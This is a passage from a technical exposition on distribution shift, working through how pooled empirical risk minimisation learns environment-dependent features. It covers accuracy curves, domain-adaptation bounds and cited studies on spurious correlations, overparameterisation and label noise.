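$$(w_c,w_e)=\frac{(1+v,\ \bar m)}{2(1+v)+\bar m^2}\ \propto\ \left(1,\ \frac{\bar m}{1+v}\right).$$

The rule needs no intercept because the classes are balanced and their means are exact opposites.

The weight on the environment-dependent feature is its average signal, m̄, divided by its total variance within a class, 1 + v. The 1 is ordinary noise, and v comes from the differences between environments, which pooled training treats as extra noise because it ignores which environment each example came from. If the feature has the same mean in every training environment, v is zero and pooled training gives it the same weight as an invariant feature of the same strength.

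Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, derive weights of the same form with Fisher's linear discriminant, which finds the direction in which the classes are furthest apart relative to their spread. In their model, m is +1 in most of the data and −1 in a fraction δ of it, so m̄ = 1 − 2δ and v = 4δ(1 − δ). With noise of variance 1 and δ = 5%, the weights are (1, 0.76). The accuracy formula gives 91.9% in the majority environment and 57.7% in the reversed one, even though the training data included the reversed environment.

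The least-squares weights depend only on means and covariances, so they do not require Gaussian features. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) solves the pooled problem for any symmetric noise, including noise correlated between features. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, √(wᵀΣw) replaces the length of w in the accuracy formula, and the distribution function of the actual noise replaces Φ. In a Gaussian example plotted in the paper, 4% of the training data have the reversed relation between feature and label. The formulas give the pooled rule an accuracy of almost 100% on the other 96% of the data and about 46% on the reversed examples.

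Most classifiers minimise logistic loss, not squared loss, so their weights have no closed form. At the minimum, the ratio w_e/w_c is an average of the training values of m, with each environment weighted by the average probability that the fitted model assigns to the wrong label there. With two equally large training environments at m = 0.5 and m = 1.5, these probabilities are about 18% and 8%, and the ratio is about 0.80. Least squares gives exactly 0.8. The two losses generally give different ratios, but here the difference is too small to affect the curve.

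### A worked example

Those two training environments have m̄ = 1 and v = 0.25, so the pooled weights are proportional to (1, 0.8). The accuracy curve is

$$A(m)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+0.8\,m}{1.281}\right).$$

| m in the test environment | Pooled ERM | Invariant-only classifier | In-environment optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.9% | 84.1% | 98.7% |
| 1 | 92.0% | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.5 | 86.3% | 84.1% | 86.8% |
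| 0 | 78.3% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| −1 | 56.2% | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| −1.25 | 50.0% | 84.1% | 94.5% |
| −2 | 32.0% | 84.1% | 98.7% |

Pooled ERM's in-distribution accuracy is 91.0%, the average of 86.3% at m = 0.5 and 95.7% at m = 1.5. The invariant-only classifier reaches 84.1% in every environment. Pooled ERM is therefore better in both training environments, by almost seven points on average, and an experimenter comparing the two on held-out training data would choose it.

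The curves cross at m = 0.35, only 0.15 below the weaker training environment. If ρ is the ratio w_e/w_c, the crossing point is

$$m^*=\frac{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}-1}{\rho},$$

which is always positive and always less than ρ/2. The environment-dependent feature thus starts to do harm before it loses all connection with the label. At m = 0 it carries no information, but it still adds noise to the score, and this noise costs the pooled rule almost six points compared with the invariant-only classifier.

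Accuracy falls slowly at first, by about 9 points for each unit decrease in m near m = 1. The rate rises to 25 points per unit at m = −1.25, where the rule performs at chance, and then falls again as accuracy approaches zero. All of this curvature comes from Φ. Plotting Φ⁻¹(A), the probit of the accuracy, against m gives a straight line with slope w_e/√(w_c² + w_e²), which is 0.62 here. Experimenters can use this to check a simulation, since the transformed points should lie on a line when the classifier is linear and only m changes.

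A complete reversal, from m = 1 to m = −1, does not push the pooled rule's accuracy below chance, because the invariant feature has the larger weight and, on average, contributes more to the prediction than the reversed feature. Accuracy falls to 50% only at m = −1/ρ. A mirror-image reversal takes it below 50% only if m̄²/(1 + v) exceeds 1, which means that the environment-dependent feature was more useful in training than the invariant one. Garg and colleagues consider such a case, in which the environment-dependent feature has a mean of 2 and the invariant feature a mean of 1. The best rule for the unreversed examples is wrong on 1.3% of them and, by the accuracy formula, on 91% of the reversed examples.

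### Harder task or failure to transfer

Part of the accuracy loss is the fall in the in-environment optimum, which no classifier could avoid. The rest comes from the fixed classifier falling further below that optimum, and it measures how badly the learned rule transfers. The table shows both parts, in percentage points, for moves away from m = 1. Negative entries are gains.

| New value of m | Total loss | Harder task | Failure to transfer |
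|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5.9 | −6.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 13.8 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| −1 | 35.8 | 0 | 35.8 |
| −2 | 60.0 | −6.6 | 66.6 |

When the feature weakens from m = 1 to m = 0.5, nearly all of the loss is unavoidable, and retraining in the new environment would recover only about half a point of accuracy. At m = 0, about two fifths of the loss comes from the learned rule failing to transfer. A full reversal to m = −1 leaves the task as difficult as it was at m = 1, so the entire loss comes from the learned rule. At m = −2 the task is easier than at m = 1, but the pooled rule gets two thirds of the examples wrong.

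The first few points of a decline in accuracy are therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned something that does not carry over to new environments. An accuracy of 86.3% at m = 0.5 is 5.7 points below 92.0%, but only 0.5 points below the best possible accuracy there, which is 86.8%.

*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) measures a loss of accuracy that is almost entirely a failure to transfer. The artificial data are points in a plane, arranged like the blades of a windmill. Two binary variables determine each point's position: A sets which blade it lies on, and B sets its distance from the centre. B equals A in 39,600 of the 40,000 training examples, and the experimenters set B at random in the other 400. Because the blades are curved, A is hard to read from a point's position, while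 B is easy to read.

A small neural network trained by ERM predicted A correctly for 99.97% of fresh examples in which B equalled A, but for only 58.56% of those with a random B. A point's position determines A exactly in both cases, so the best possible accuracy in each environment is 100% and the whole loss of 41 points is a failure to transfer. A random B agrees with A half the time. If the network was right on nearly all the examples where the two agreed, it was right on only about 17% of the rest, so it must have been predicting A mostly from B. The drop is much larger than the 14 points that the linear rule loses between m = 1 and m = 0, mainly because the network put much more weight on the easy variable.

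### The direction of the shift

The gap so far has run along one line, from a strong positive m to a strong negative one. Other shifts of the same feature have different limits. If the test environment moves the feature by δ in both classes and multiplies its noise variance by k, the accuracy of a linear rule with its threshold at zero is

$$A=\tfrac12\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_c+w_em+w_e\delta}{s}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_c+w_em-w_e\delta}{s}\right)\right],\qquad s=\sqrt{w_c^2+k\,w_e^2}.$$

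The first term inside the brackets is the accuracy in class +1 and the second is the accuracy in class −1. For the weights (1, 0.8) and a starting accuracy of 92.0%, the formula gives:

| Shift away from m = 1 | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the mean (m = −1, −2, −4) | 56.2% | 32.0% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Offset both classes (δ = 1, 2, 4) | 88.1% | 77.9% | 56.9% | 50% |
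| Inflate the noise variance (k = 4, 25, 100) | 83.0% | 66.9% | 58.8% | 50% |

A large offset pushes every score to the same side of the threshold, so the classifier assigns all examples to one class and is right on the half that belong to it. Large noise makes its predictions effectively random. Accuracy doesn't fall below 50% because neither shift makes the classifier systematically wrong. A better classifier could avoid more of the loss from an offset than from noise. An offset leaves the in-environment optimum at 92.1%, since a retrained classifier would only need to move its threshold. With the noise variance at 25, the optimum falls to 84.6%, which accounts for 7.5 of the 25 points lost.

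Accuracy can approach zero only if the feature is both reversed and strong. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) makes the same point about expected loss in a linear-Gaussian model, where the loss can be arbitrarily high if a new environment reverses and magnifies the correlations seen in training. Rosenfeld and colleagues give a condition under which the error of a pooled logistic classifier exceeds 97.5%. The condition is roughly that the reversed features outweigh the invariant ones in the average score by at least two standard deviations of the score. The worked example meets this condition at about m = −4.5.

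Rosenfeld and colleagues also simulated a reversal, with three invariant and six environment-dependent features. The invariant features alone allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the environment-dependent features alone allowed 99.8%. When they negated the environment-dependent means at test time, pooled ERM failed catastrophically. The formula predicts this failure, giving less than 1% accuracy after the reversal for a single training environment with those two accuracies.

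With more features, some large shifts have no effect on accuracy. Suppose there are two environment-dependent features and four training environments, one for each combination of the means 0.5 and 1.5. The pooled weights are then (1, 0.8, 0.8), and accuracy is 95.7% when both means equal 1. If a test environment raises one mean by 3 and lowers the other by 3, the means become 4 and −2. The second feature's mean has changed sign and doubled in size, but the average score is the same, and so is the accuracy. A change in the means that is orthogonal to the learned weights never affects accuracy, however large it is. A classifier trained in the new environment would still do better, with accuracy above 99.9%.

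Shifts in random directions are nearly orthogonal to the weights when there are many features. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) proves this for a Gaussian model in which each class has mean ±μ and noise of standard deviation σ in each of d features. At test time the mean becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise becomes γσ. If A and A′ are a linear classifier's accuracies before and after the shift, and the classifier depends only on the training data, then with probability at least 1 − δ (where δ is now a probability, not an offset)

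$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(A')-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

The right-hand side is 0.086 when α = γ = 1, the random shift is as long as one standard deviation of the noise, there are 1,000 features and δ = 0.05. A classifier with 92% accuracy then stays between 90.6% and 93.2%. Accuracy in this model depends on the ratio α/γ, that is, on how much the class means shrink relative to the noise. In the simulations, logistic and ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) followed the predicted line. The theorem does not cover a reversal, because a reversal moves the means directly against the weights learned in training and so is not random with respect to the classifier.

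A rule that ignores the environment-dependent feature is safe from all of these shifts, and Garg and colleagues prove that it is the best linear choice for the worse of two mirror-image environments. If the feature has mean μ_e in one and −μ_e in the other, and the invariant feature has mean μ_c, the lower of the two probits is

$$\frac{w_c\,\mu_c-|w_e|\,\mu_e}{\sqrt{w_c^2+w_e^2}}\ \le\ \mu_c,$$

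with equality only if w_e = 0 and w_c is positive. This safety has a price wherever the feature would have helped. In their example with means of 2 and 1, the invariant-only classifier has an error of 15.9% in both environments, compared with 1.3% for a rule fitted to one of them and used only there.

Whether pooled ERM is the better choice depends on how likely a reversal is. In the worked example, pooled ERM has an accuracy of 92.0% at m = 1 and 56.2% at m = −1, while the invariant-only classifier has 84.1% in both. If these are the only possible test environments, pooled ERM has the higher expected accuracy when the probability of a reversal is below 22%. For worst-case accuracy, the invariant-only classifier is better whenever a reversal is possible.

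### What a distance can guarantee

Theorists can write down the accuracy curve only for a model with known parameters, so they have looked for guarantees that depend only on how far apart two environments are. The simplest uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. A correct prediction is an event, so the accuracy of a fixed classifier cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the two environments' joint distributions of inputs and labels.

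In the Gaussian model, the distance between environments with means m and m′ is 2Φ(|m − m′|/2) − 1. The environments at m = −1 and m = 3 are therefore both 0.683 from the one at m = 1, where accuracy is 92.0%. The bound guarantees at least 92.0% − 68.3% = 23.7% accuracy in both. The actual accuracy is 56.2% at m = −1, a fall of 36 points, and 99.6% at m = 3, a rise of almost 8. Any distance that depends only on |m − m′| has this defect, because it can have the same value whether a feature has reversed or become more reliable.

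However, no smaller bound would hold for every classifier. A classifier that uses only the environment-dependent feature is right 84.1% of the time at m = 1 and 15.9% at m = −1, a loss of 68.3 points, which equals the bound. The bound is loose for pooled ERM because the pooled rule also uses the invariant feature, and a distance between environments does not measure what a particular classifier has learned.

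Total variation between joint distributions also requires labels from the test environment. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, separate the part that depends on inputs alone. They call the training environment the source S and the test environment the target T, and write ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for the error rates of a classifier h. Their first bound is

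$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+d_1(D_S,D_T)+\min\big\{\mathbb E_{D_S}|f_S-f_T|,\ \mathbb E_{D_T}|f_S-f_T|\big\}.$$

Here D_S and D_T are the input distributions, d₁ is twice the total variation distance between them, and f_S and f_T give the probability of the positive label for each input, so the last term measures how much the relation between inputs and labels has changed. For the move from m = 1 to m = −1, the total variation distance between the inputs is 0.466, so d₁ is 0.932. Adding the source error of 8% brings the bound above 100% even without the last term, so it gives no guarantee about the test error.

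*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024), a set of university slides, presents a related bound on how far the target error of a classifier trained on source data can exceed the lowest target error of any classifier in the set. The bound has separate terms for the limited sample, the change in the labels given the inputs, and the change in the inputs. This resembles the split into a harder task and a failure to transfer, except that the terms are upper limits and can be far larger than the actual losses. For the same reversal, the term for the change in inputs is again 0.932.

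Ben-David and colleagues object to d₁ for two reasons. Finite samples cannot give an accurate estimate of it for arbitrary distributions, and it takes into account every possible event, including many that have nothing to do with the classifiers under consideration. Their main bound, the three-term sum mentioned earlier, restricts attention to a set H of candidate classifiers. With unlimited data it reads

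$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\big].$$

Half of the divergence d_HΔH is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees in the source and how often it disagrees in the target. If no pair disagrees much more often in one environment than in the other, an error that does not appear in the source cannot become common in the target merely because the inputs have changed. When the combined error λ is large, no classifier in H is good in both environments, so low error in the source is no reason to expect low error in the target.

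Both terms are easy to calculate for linear rules in the worked example. Between m = 1 and m = −1, the divergence is determined by two rules, one that uses only z_c and one that uses only z_e. They disagree on 26.7% of inputs in the source and 73.3% in the target, so half the divergence is 0.466. The invariant-only classifier has the lowest combined error, so λ is 2 × 15.9%, or 0.317. The bound on the pooled rule's error is then 0.080 + 0.466 + 0.317 = 0.863, which guarantees an accuracy of 13.7%, compared with an actual accuracy of 56.2%.

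The term λ depends on the direction of the shift. For the shift from m = 1 to m = 3, it is only about 0.08, because a rule that uses both features does well in both environments. But the bound still adds a positive divergence to the source error, so it allows the error to rise, although the error actually falls from 8% to 0.4%.

With finite samples there is a further term for the error in estimating the divergence. If H has VC dimension d (a measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is) and there are n unlabelled inputs from each environment, this term is

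$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2n)+\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Linear rules with two weights and no intercept have d = 2. With 10,000 inputs from each environment and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.26, which alone would make the guarantee for the reversal vacuous.

Ben-David and colleagues extend their theory to training on several sources, as pooled ERM does, with two bounds. The first averages the divergence between the target and each source. The second uses the divergence between the target and the mixture of all sources, which can be smaller because a mixture may resemble the target more closely than any single source does. The second bound is the natural one for pooled training, but it requires a single classifier that does well on both the mixture and the target. In the worked example, no linear rule does so once m is strongly negative.

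Such bounds can still be useful for ranking environments. Ben-David and colleagues tested this on Amazon product reviews. They trained linear classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones for other kinds of product, then tested them on clothing reviews. To estimate the distance between each source and clothing, they trained another linear classifier to tell the two kinds of review apart, taking easier separation to mean greater distance. More distant sources led to higher error, as the theory suggests. But for books and DVDs the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so the bound gave no useful numerical guarantee even though the ranking was informative. Reviews are a favourable case, because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for every product and λ is therefore small.

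A more recent result uses Wasserstein distance, the average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the excess loss of ERM in the target by L times this distance, plus a remainder that includes sampling error, where L limits how fast the loss can change as an example moves. They give an example in which the loss grows in proportion to the distance, so the linear dependence cannot be improved in general.

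Their bound applies only to losses without jumps, so it covers the logistic loss but not the error rate. In the Gaussian model, the distance between two environments is |m − m′| if only the features can move and the labels are fixed. The logistic weights in the worked example are about (2, 1.6), so under a strong reversal the average logistic loss rises by about 1.6 for each further unit of m. Accuracy flattens out as it approaches zero, so plots of loss and accuracy can give opposite impressions of where the damage is worst. Since m = −1 and m = 3 are both two units from m = 1, this distance, like total variation, does not distinguish the direction of a shift.

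### Squared error in the regression chain

Squared error has no ceiling, so the curve for regression has a different shape. In the chain of Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, and σ² is the variance of both X₁ and the noise in Y. The quantity Y − X₁ is exactly that noise, and X₂ − X₁ is the same noise plus an independent error of variance 1. Pooled least squares therefore predicts Y as

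$$\hat Y=X_1+b\,(X_2-X_1),\qquad b=\frac{\overline{\sigma^2}}{\overline{\sigma^2}+1},$$

where the bar denotes the average over the training environments. If σ² is 1 in one environment and 4 in another of equal size, the average is 2.5. The weight on X₂ is then b = 0.714, and the weight on X₁ is 0.286.

Suppose a test environment with σ² = 2.5 adds a constant d to X₂ and changes nothing else. Every prediction moves by 0.714d while Y stays where it was, so the mean squared error becomes

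$$0.714+b^2d^2=0.714+0.51\,d^2.$$

The first number equals b only because the test value of σ² equals the training average. The rule that predicts Y from X₁ alone has an error of 2.5 for every value of d.

| Displacement d of X₂ | Error of pooled least squares | Error of the X₁ rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.76 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5.31 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 51.7 | 2.5 |

The pooled rule is better until |d| reaches √3.5, or 1.87, which is about three quarters of the standard deviation of X₂ in this environment. The added error grows with the square of d, so it is small for small displacements but increases ever faster for larger ones, whereas a classifier's accuracy would level off.

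The error depends on which variable shifts. If the test environment adds 10 to X₁ instead, Y and X₂ rise by 10 through the chain. The prediction also rises by 10, so the pooled rule's error remains 0.71.

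## Why does pooled training learn a rule that does not carry over?

In the Gaussian classification model, the invariant feature only partly predicts the label, so pooled ERM lowers its training error by also using the environment-dependent feature. If both features have means of ±1 in training and noise variances σ_c² and σ_e², the best weights for the training data are in the ratio 1/σ_c² to 1/σ_e². *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, where relying more on an environment-dependent feature can lower the loss on fresh data from the training distribution.

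Pooled ERM also relies on environment-dependent features in tasks where the invariant features would suffice on their own, which this explanation does not predict. It predicts that the reliance should vanish once the invariant features are good enough. For example, with σ_c² = 0.01 and σ_e² = 1, the invariant feature gets a hundred times the weight of the environment-dependent one. Similarly, an animal's shape usually shows whether it is a cow or a camel, so a classifier that can recognise shapes gains little from using the background.

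### When the invariant features would suffice

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, designed tasks that rule out the obvious explanations for this failure. The invariant features determine the label exactly, and their distribution is the same in every environment. The single environment-dependent feature takes two values in training, is independent of the invariant features given the label, and is not mixed with them.

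One such task is to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Nagarajan and colleagues converted each image into 50,000 random features, enough for a linear classifier to fit every training digit. They then added a feature equal to +100 or −100, about a tenth of the length of the digit's own feature vector. They varied how often its sign matched the label in training, but it never matched at test time. Test accuracy fell progressively as they raised the training match rate from 50%, where the feature carries no information, to 100%. They found a similar result with two classes of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

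This experiment used the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches this classifier when a linear rule can fit all the data, so pooled ERM ends up near it after very long training.

The simplest version of the task does not reproduce the failure. Let the invariant feature equal the label, ±1, and let the other feature be +1 or −1 and agree with the label in a share p of the examples. The data consist of four points at the corners of a square. For every p below 1, the maximum-margin boundary does not depend on the environment-dependent feature, because p changes only how often each point appears, which does not move the boundary. A correlation in the training data therefore does not by itself explain why a classifier relies on that feature. Nagarajan and colleagues found two additional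 causes, which they call geometric and statistical skews.

### The geometric cause

A maximum-margin classifier is the rule with the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side:

$$\min_w \|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every example } i$$

The examples closest to the boundary determine how long the weights must be, and in real data a larger set usually contains harder examples. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that the necessary length grows with the number of examples, though they did not prove why. The majority group, in which the environment-dependent feature agrees with the label, therefore needs longer weights on the invariant features than the minority group does.

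Suppose the hardest majority example has an invariant feature of 1 in the direction of its label, and the hardest minority example has one of 5. The environment-dependent feature is 2 in size, with the correct sign in the majority and the wrong sign in the minority. The constraints are

$$w_c+2w_e\ge1,\qquad 5w_c-2w_e\ge1.$$

A rule that uses only the invariant feature needs w_c = 1, for a squared length of 1. The weights (⅓, ⅓) also satisfy both constraints, with a squared length of only 2/9, and are the maximum-margin solution. The environment-dependent feature raises the scores of the hard majority examples enough to meet the threshold. It lowers the scores of the few minority examples, but these are easy enough to meet the threshold anyway. If a test environment reverses the feature on the hardest majority example, the score becomes ⅓ − ⅔ = −⅓ and the prediction is wrong.

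The general result depends on a ratio κ, which is the weight length needed to fit the minority from invariant features alone, divided by the length needed to fit all the data that way. For an environment-dependent feature with values ±1, its weight satisfies roughly

$$1-2\sqrt{\kappa}\ \le\ w_e\ \le\ \frac1\kappa-1.$$

If κ = 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the feature lowers the score of an example with a margin of 1 by at least 1.6 and changes the prediction. If κ = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. Higher agreement in training shrinks the minority and lowers κ, so the bounds explain the decline that Nagarajan and colleagues measured.

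They found the same pattern in a dataset on obesity. A linear classifier trained on the original data had perfect test accuracy and almost ignored whether a person used public transport. They then selected a training set in which public transport use agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The new classifier was 99.5% accurate on test cases where the two agreed and 57.2% where they disagreed, although the other features still determined the label.

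People may not be able to see the feature responsible by looking at the data. In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs blue or green at random, with about 0.1% of the training images green. Tint had no relation to the label, yet a neural network lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy when every test image was green. They attribute this to the difference between the blue and green channels, which contains a copy of the image that changes sign when the tint changes. A rule that uses this copy works on nearly all the training images but fails on green ones.

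### The statistical cause

Gradient descent can also depend on the environment-dependent feature when the maximum-margin classifier does not. In the four-point task with exponential loss, which behaves much like logistic loss, Nagarajan and colleagues solve for the weights at training time t:

$$w_c+w_e=\ln(1+2pt),\qquad w_c-w_e=\ln\big(1+2(1-p)t\big)$$

At the start, every example has the same loss, and the average gradient pushes w_e in proportion to 2p − 1, the feature's correlation with the label. Once the classifier fits the examples, the gradients become very small. The invariant weight continues to grow, but only logarithmically, while w_e levels off at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)). The ratio of the two therefore declines extremely slowly:

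| Agreement in training, p | w_e/w_c at t = 10 | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

Despite the leftover weight, the classifier stays right on all four points even if every background reverses, because the ratio is below 1. Errors appear if the test environment also magnifies the feature. With a ratio of 0.43, a reversed feature about 2.3 times its training size is enough. An experiment that only reverses the feature at its original strength could therefore miss the classifier's dependence on it.

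To isolate the statistical cause in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with an added feature that agreed with the label and one in which the feature disagreed with it. They then duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication adds no harder examples, so it leaves the geometry unchanged. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the duplicated data were less robust to changes in the feature than networks trained on balanced data. On CIFAR-10, even the network trained on balanced data was not completely robust, which suggests that neural networks also rely on such features for reasons the linear theory does not cover.

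Neither cause has much effect on some easy tasks. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) placed examples in four well-separated circles in a plane, one for each combination of two binary variables. Small neural networks trained by ERM relied on the second variable to predict the first only once the two were made to agree in about 99% of the data. When training batches sampled separately from the examples where the variables disagreed, 1% of such examples was enough to remove the problem. ERM can therefore learn a good rule despite a strong correlation if the classes are easy to separate and the data include some exceptions.

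### Features of different sizes

The scale of a feature also affects how much a classifier uses it. In the cows and camels problem of Aubin and colleagues, the animal features are a hundred times smaller than the background features, so a penalty on squared weights is 10,000 times larger for the animal features when both have the same effect on the score. Gradient descent is also slower to use the animal features, because a feature's contribution to the score changes at a rate proportional to the square of its size.

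In the worked example with training means of 0.5 and 1.5, pooled least squares without a penalty gives the invariant and environment-dependent signals weights in the ratio 1 to 0.8, whatever their units. If the invariant feature is shrunk by a factor of 100 and a penalty of 0.001 times the squared length of the weights is added, the ratio becomes 1 to 8.8, measured by the weights' effect on the score. Accuracy falls from 92.0% to 86.6% at m = 1, and from 56.2% to 18.9% after a reversal to m = −1. The data still contain the same information, and the penalty would have almost no effect if the features were equally large.

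The environment-dependent feature can also be the one at a disadvantage. Nagarajan and colleagues note that a maximum-margin classifier gains little from using such a feature when it is very small. The feature was weak in their tinted photographs, which may be why the minority had to be so small before accuracy fell sharply.

Rescaling every input to the same variance removes the difference when each input is a separate feature. When a rotation has mixed the features, as in the scrambled version of the cows and camels problem, the small signal is a small part of every input and stays small after rescaling.

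### Larger models and memorisation

A model with enough parameters can fit its training data perfectly whichever features it uses, because it can memorise the exceptions. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studied which features such a model tends to use. Its synthetic data have 100 invariant features with means of ±1 and noise variance 100, and 100 environment-dependent features with noise variance 1. The environment-dependent features almost perfectly reveal a hidden attribute that agrees with the label in 90% of the 3,000 training examples. A model that uses all the invariant features and no others can reach 84% accuracy.

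Sagawa and colleagues fitted logistic regression to an increasing number of random nonlinear features of these inputs. They weighted the training examples so that each combination of label and attribute counted equally. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the worst-group error of large models levelled off at about 55%, even though their average error was lower. When the researchers replaced the environment-dependent features with pure noise, large models had the lowest worst-group error, so size was harmful only in combination with those features.

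Pooled training learns a rule based on the attribute because that rule leaves fewer examples to memorise. It is wrong on only the 300 minority examples, while a rule based on the invariant features is wrong on about 16% of all examples, or 480. Among rules that fit every training example, gradient descent favours the one with the smallest weight norm, and each memorised example increases that norm.

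Sagawa and colleagues prove this in a simpler model with one feature of each type and N pure-noise features. When N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so a weight along one example's noise vector changes that example's score and hardly any other. Weights that fit the data using the environment-dependent feature need a squared length of at most a constant plus a multiple of n_min, the number of minority examples, while weights that use the invariant feature need at least a multiple of n, the total number of examples. If the minority is at most one example in 2,001 and the environment-dependent feature has little noise, a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. Under similar conditions, a reweighted model without the noise features has a worst-group error below one quarter.

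These comparisons involve reweighted training, not pooled ERM. On two image datasets, Sagawa and colleagues found that unweighted ERM had poor worst-group accuracy at every model size. Small models relied on the environment-dependent feature because it lowered the average loss, and large models because relying on it left fewer examples to memorise. The main effect of increasing model size was to make reweighting ineffective, because changing the examples' positive weights does not change the maximum-margin classifier.

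Deleting majority examples does change the classifier, because it reduces the number of exceptions that a classifier using an invariant rule has to memorise. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender, reweighted training had a worst-group error of 25.6% with the smallest network and over 60% with large ones. A large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

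Larger models do not always depend more on such features. Sreekumar and Boddeti varied network size on the windmill data described earlier, where the invariant signal suffices but has a complicated shape, and found that larger networks were more robust. When they made the four circles overlap, so that the invariant signal no longer sufficed, larger networks relied more on the other variable, especially when the data contained few exceptions. Extra capacity can help a network represent a difficult invariant rule, but also memorise the cases that contradict a simpler one.

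### Label noise

Wrong labels change the number of examples that each rule has to memorise. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, consider invariant features that determine the true label and an environment-dependent feature that agrees with it in a share γ of cases. Someone then flips each label with probability η. The invariant rule has to memorise the flipped labels, ηn of them on average. The environment-dependent rule has to memorise minority examples with correct labels and majority examples with flipped ones:

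$$(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)n+\gamma\eta n$$

The difference between the two numbers is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η). With 1,000 examples and γ = 99%, an invariant rule saves ten memorised examples if the labels are clean, but only five if a quarter of the labels are wrong. An invariant rule often needs longer weights on the features themselves, because shape is harder to read than colour. Qiao and Low prove that the environment-dependent rule has the shorter weight vector overall, with high probability, if

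$$\|w_{\text{inv}}\|^2-\|w_{\text{dep}}\|^2\ \ge\ n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C,$$

where the left-hand side compares the weights on the features alone and C is the average cost of memorising one example. More label noise makes this condition easier to meet, and so does a stronger correlation. More data make it harder to meet.

A test of the prediction used 1,000 examples, five features of each type, 3,000 noise features and γ = 99%. Without label noise, the classifier was almost perfect on the minority. As label noise increased, its minority error rose much more than its majority error, and its boundary tilted towards the environment-dependent features. Enlarging the training set reduced both errors.

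The evidence from real images is less direct. In a version of Waterbirds, where photographs of water birds mostly have water in the background, flipping 10% of the training labels lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 81.5% to 64.6%. Wrong labels can also lower accuracy in other ways, so the drop doesn't measure how much more the network relied on the background. Qiao and Low conjecture that the effect of such correlations is often milder in practice than in their synthetic data.

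The effect of label noise also depends on when it is added. Colored MNIST flips the labels before assigning the colours, so the noise makes shape less predictive of the final label but does not affect how well colour predicts it. Qiao and Low's noise weakens both correlations by the same proportion. For least squares with unlimited data, such noise multiplies every weight by the same factor, 1 − 2η, so it does not change the accuracy curve for correctly labelled test data.

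### Loss without any environment-dependent feature

The rule learned by pooled ERM can fail to carry over even when the relation between inputs and labels is the same in every environment. This happens if no available rule matches that relation exactly. Pooled ERM minimises average error on the training data, so it can select a rule that makes large errors on inputs that are rare there. Accuracy then falls in test environments where those inputs are common.

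A straight line fitted to a curve is a simple example. Suppose Y = X + 0.1X² without noise, and X is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in training. The best linear rule is X + 0.1. If the mean of X moves to δ, the rule's mean squared error is 0.01(2 + 4δ² + δ⁴), which is 0.02 at δ = 0, 0.07 at δ = 1 and 1.19 at δ = 3. A line fitted in the new environment would again have an error of 0.02, so the whole increase comes from using the line fitted in training.

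Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, bound this kind of loss. Let f* be the true average label for each input, and suppose the set F of candidate rules contains one that is within ε of f* at every input. Let C be the density ratio, the largest factor by which any input is more common at test time than in training. If R_test(f) is the average of (f(x) − f*(x))² over test inputs, the ERM rule satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ (now a failure probability),

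$$R_{\text{test}}(\hat f)\ \le\ O\!\left(C\varepsilon^2+C\,\frac{\log(|F|/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

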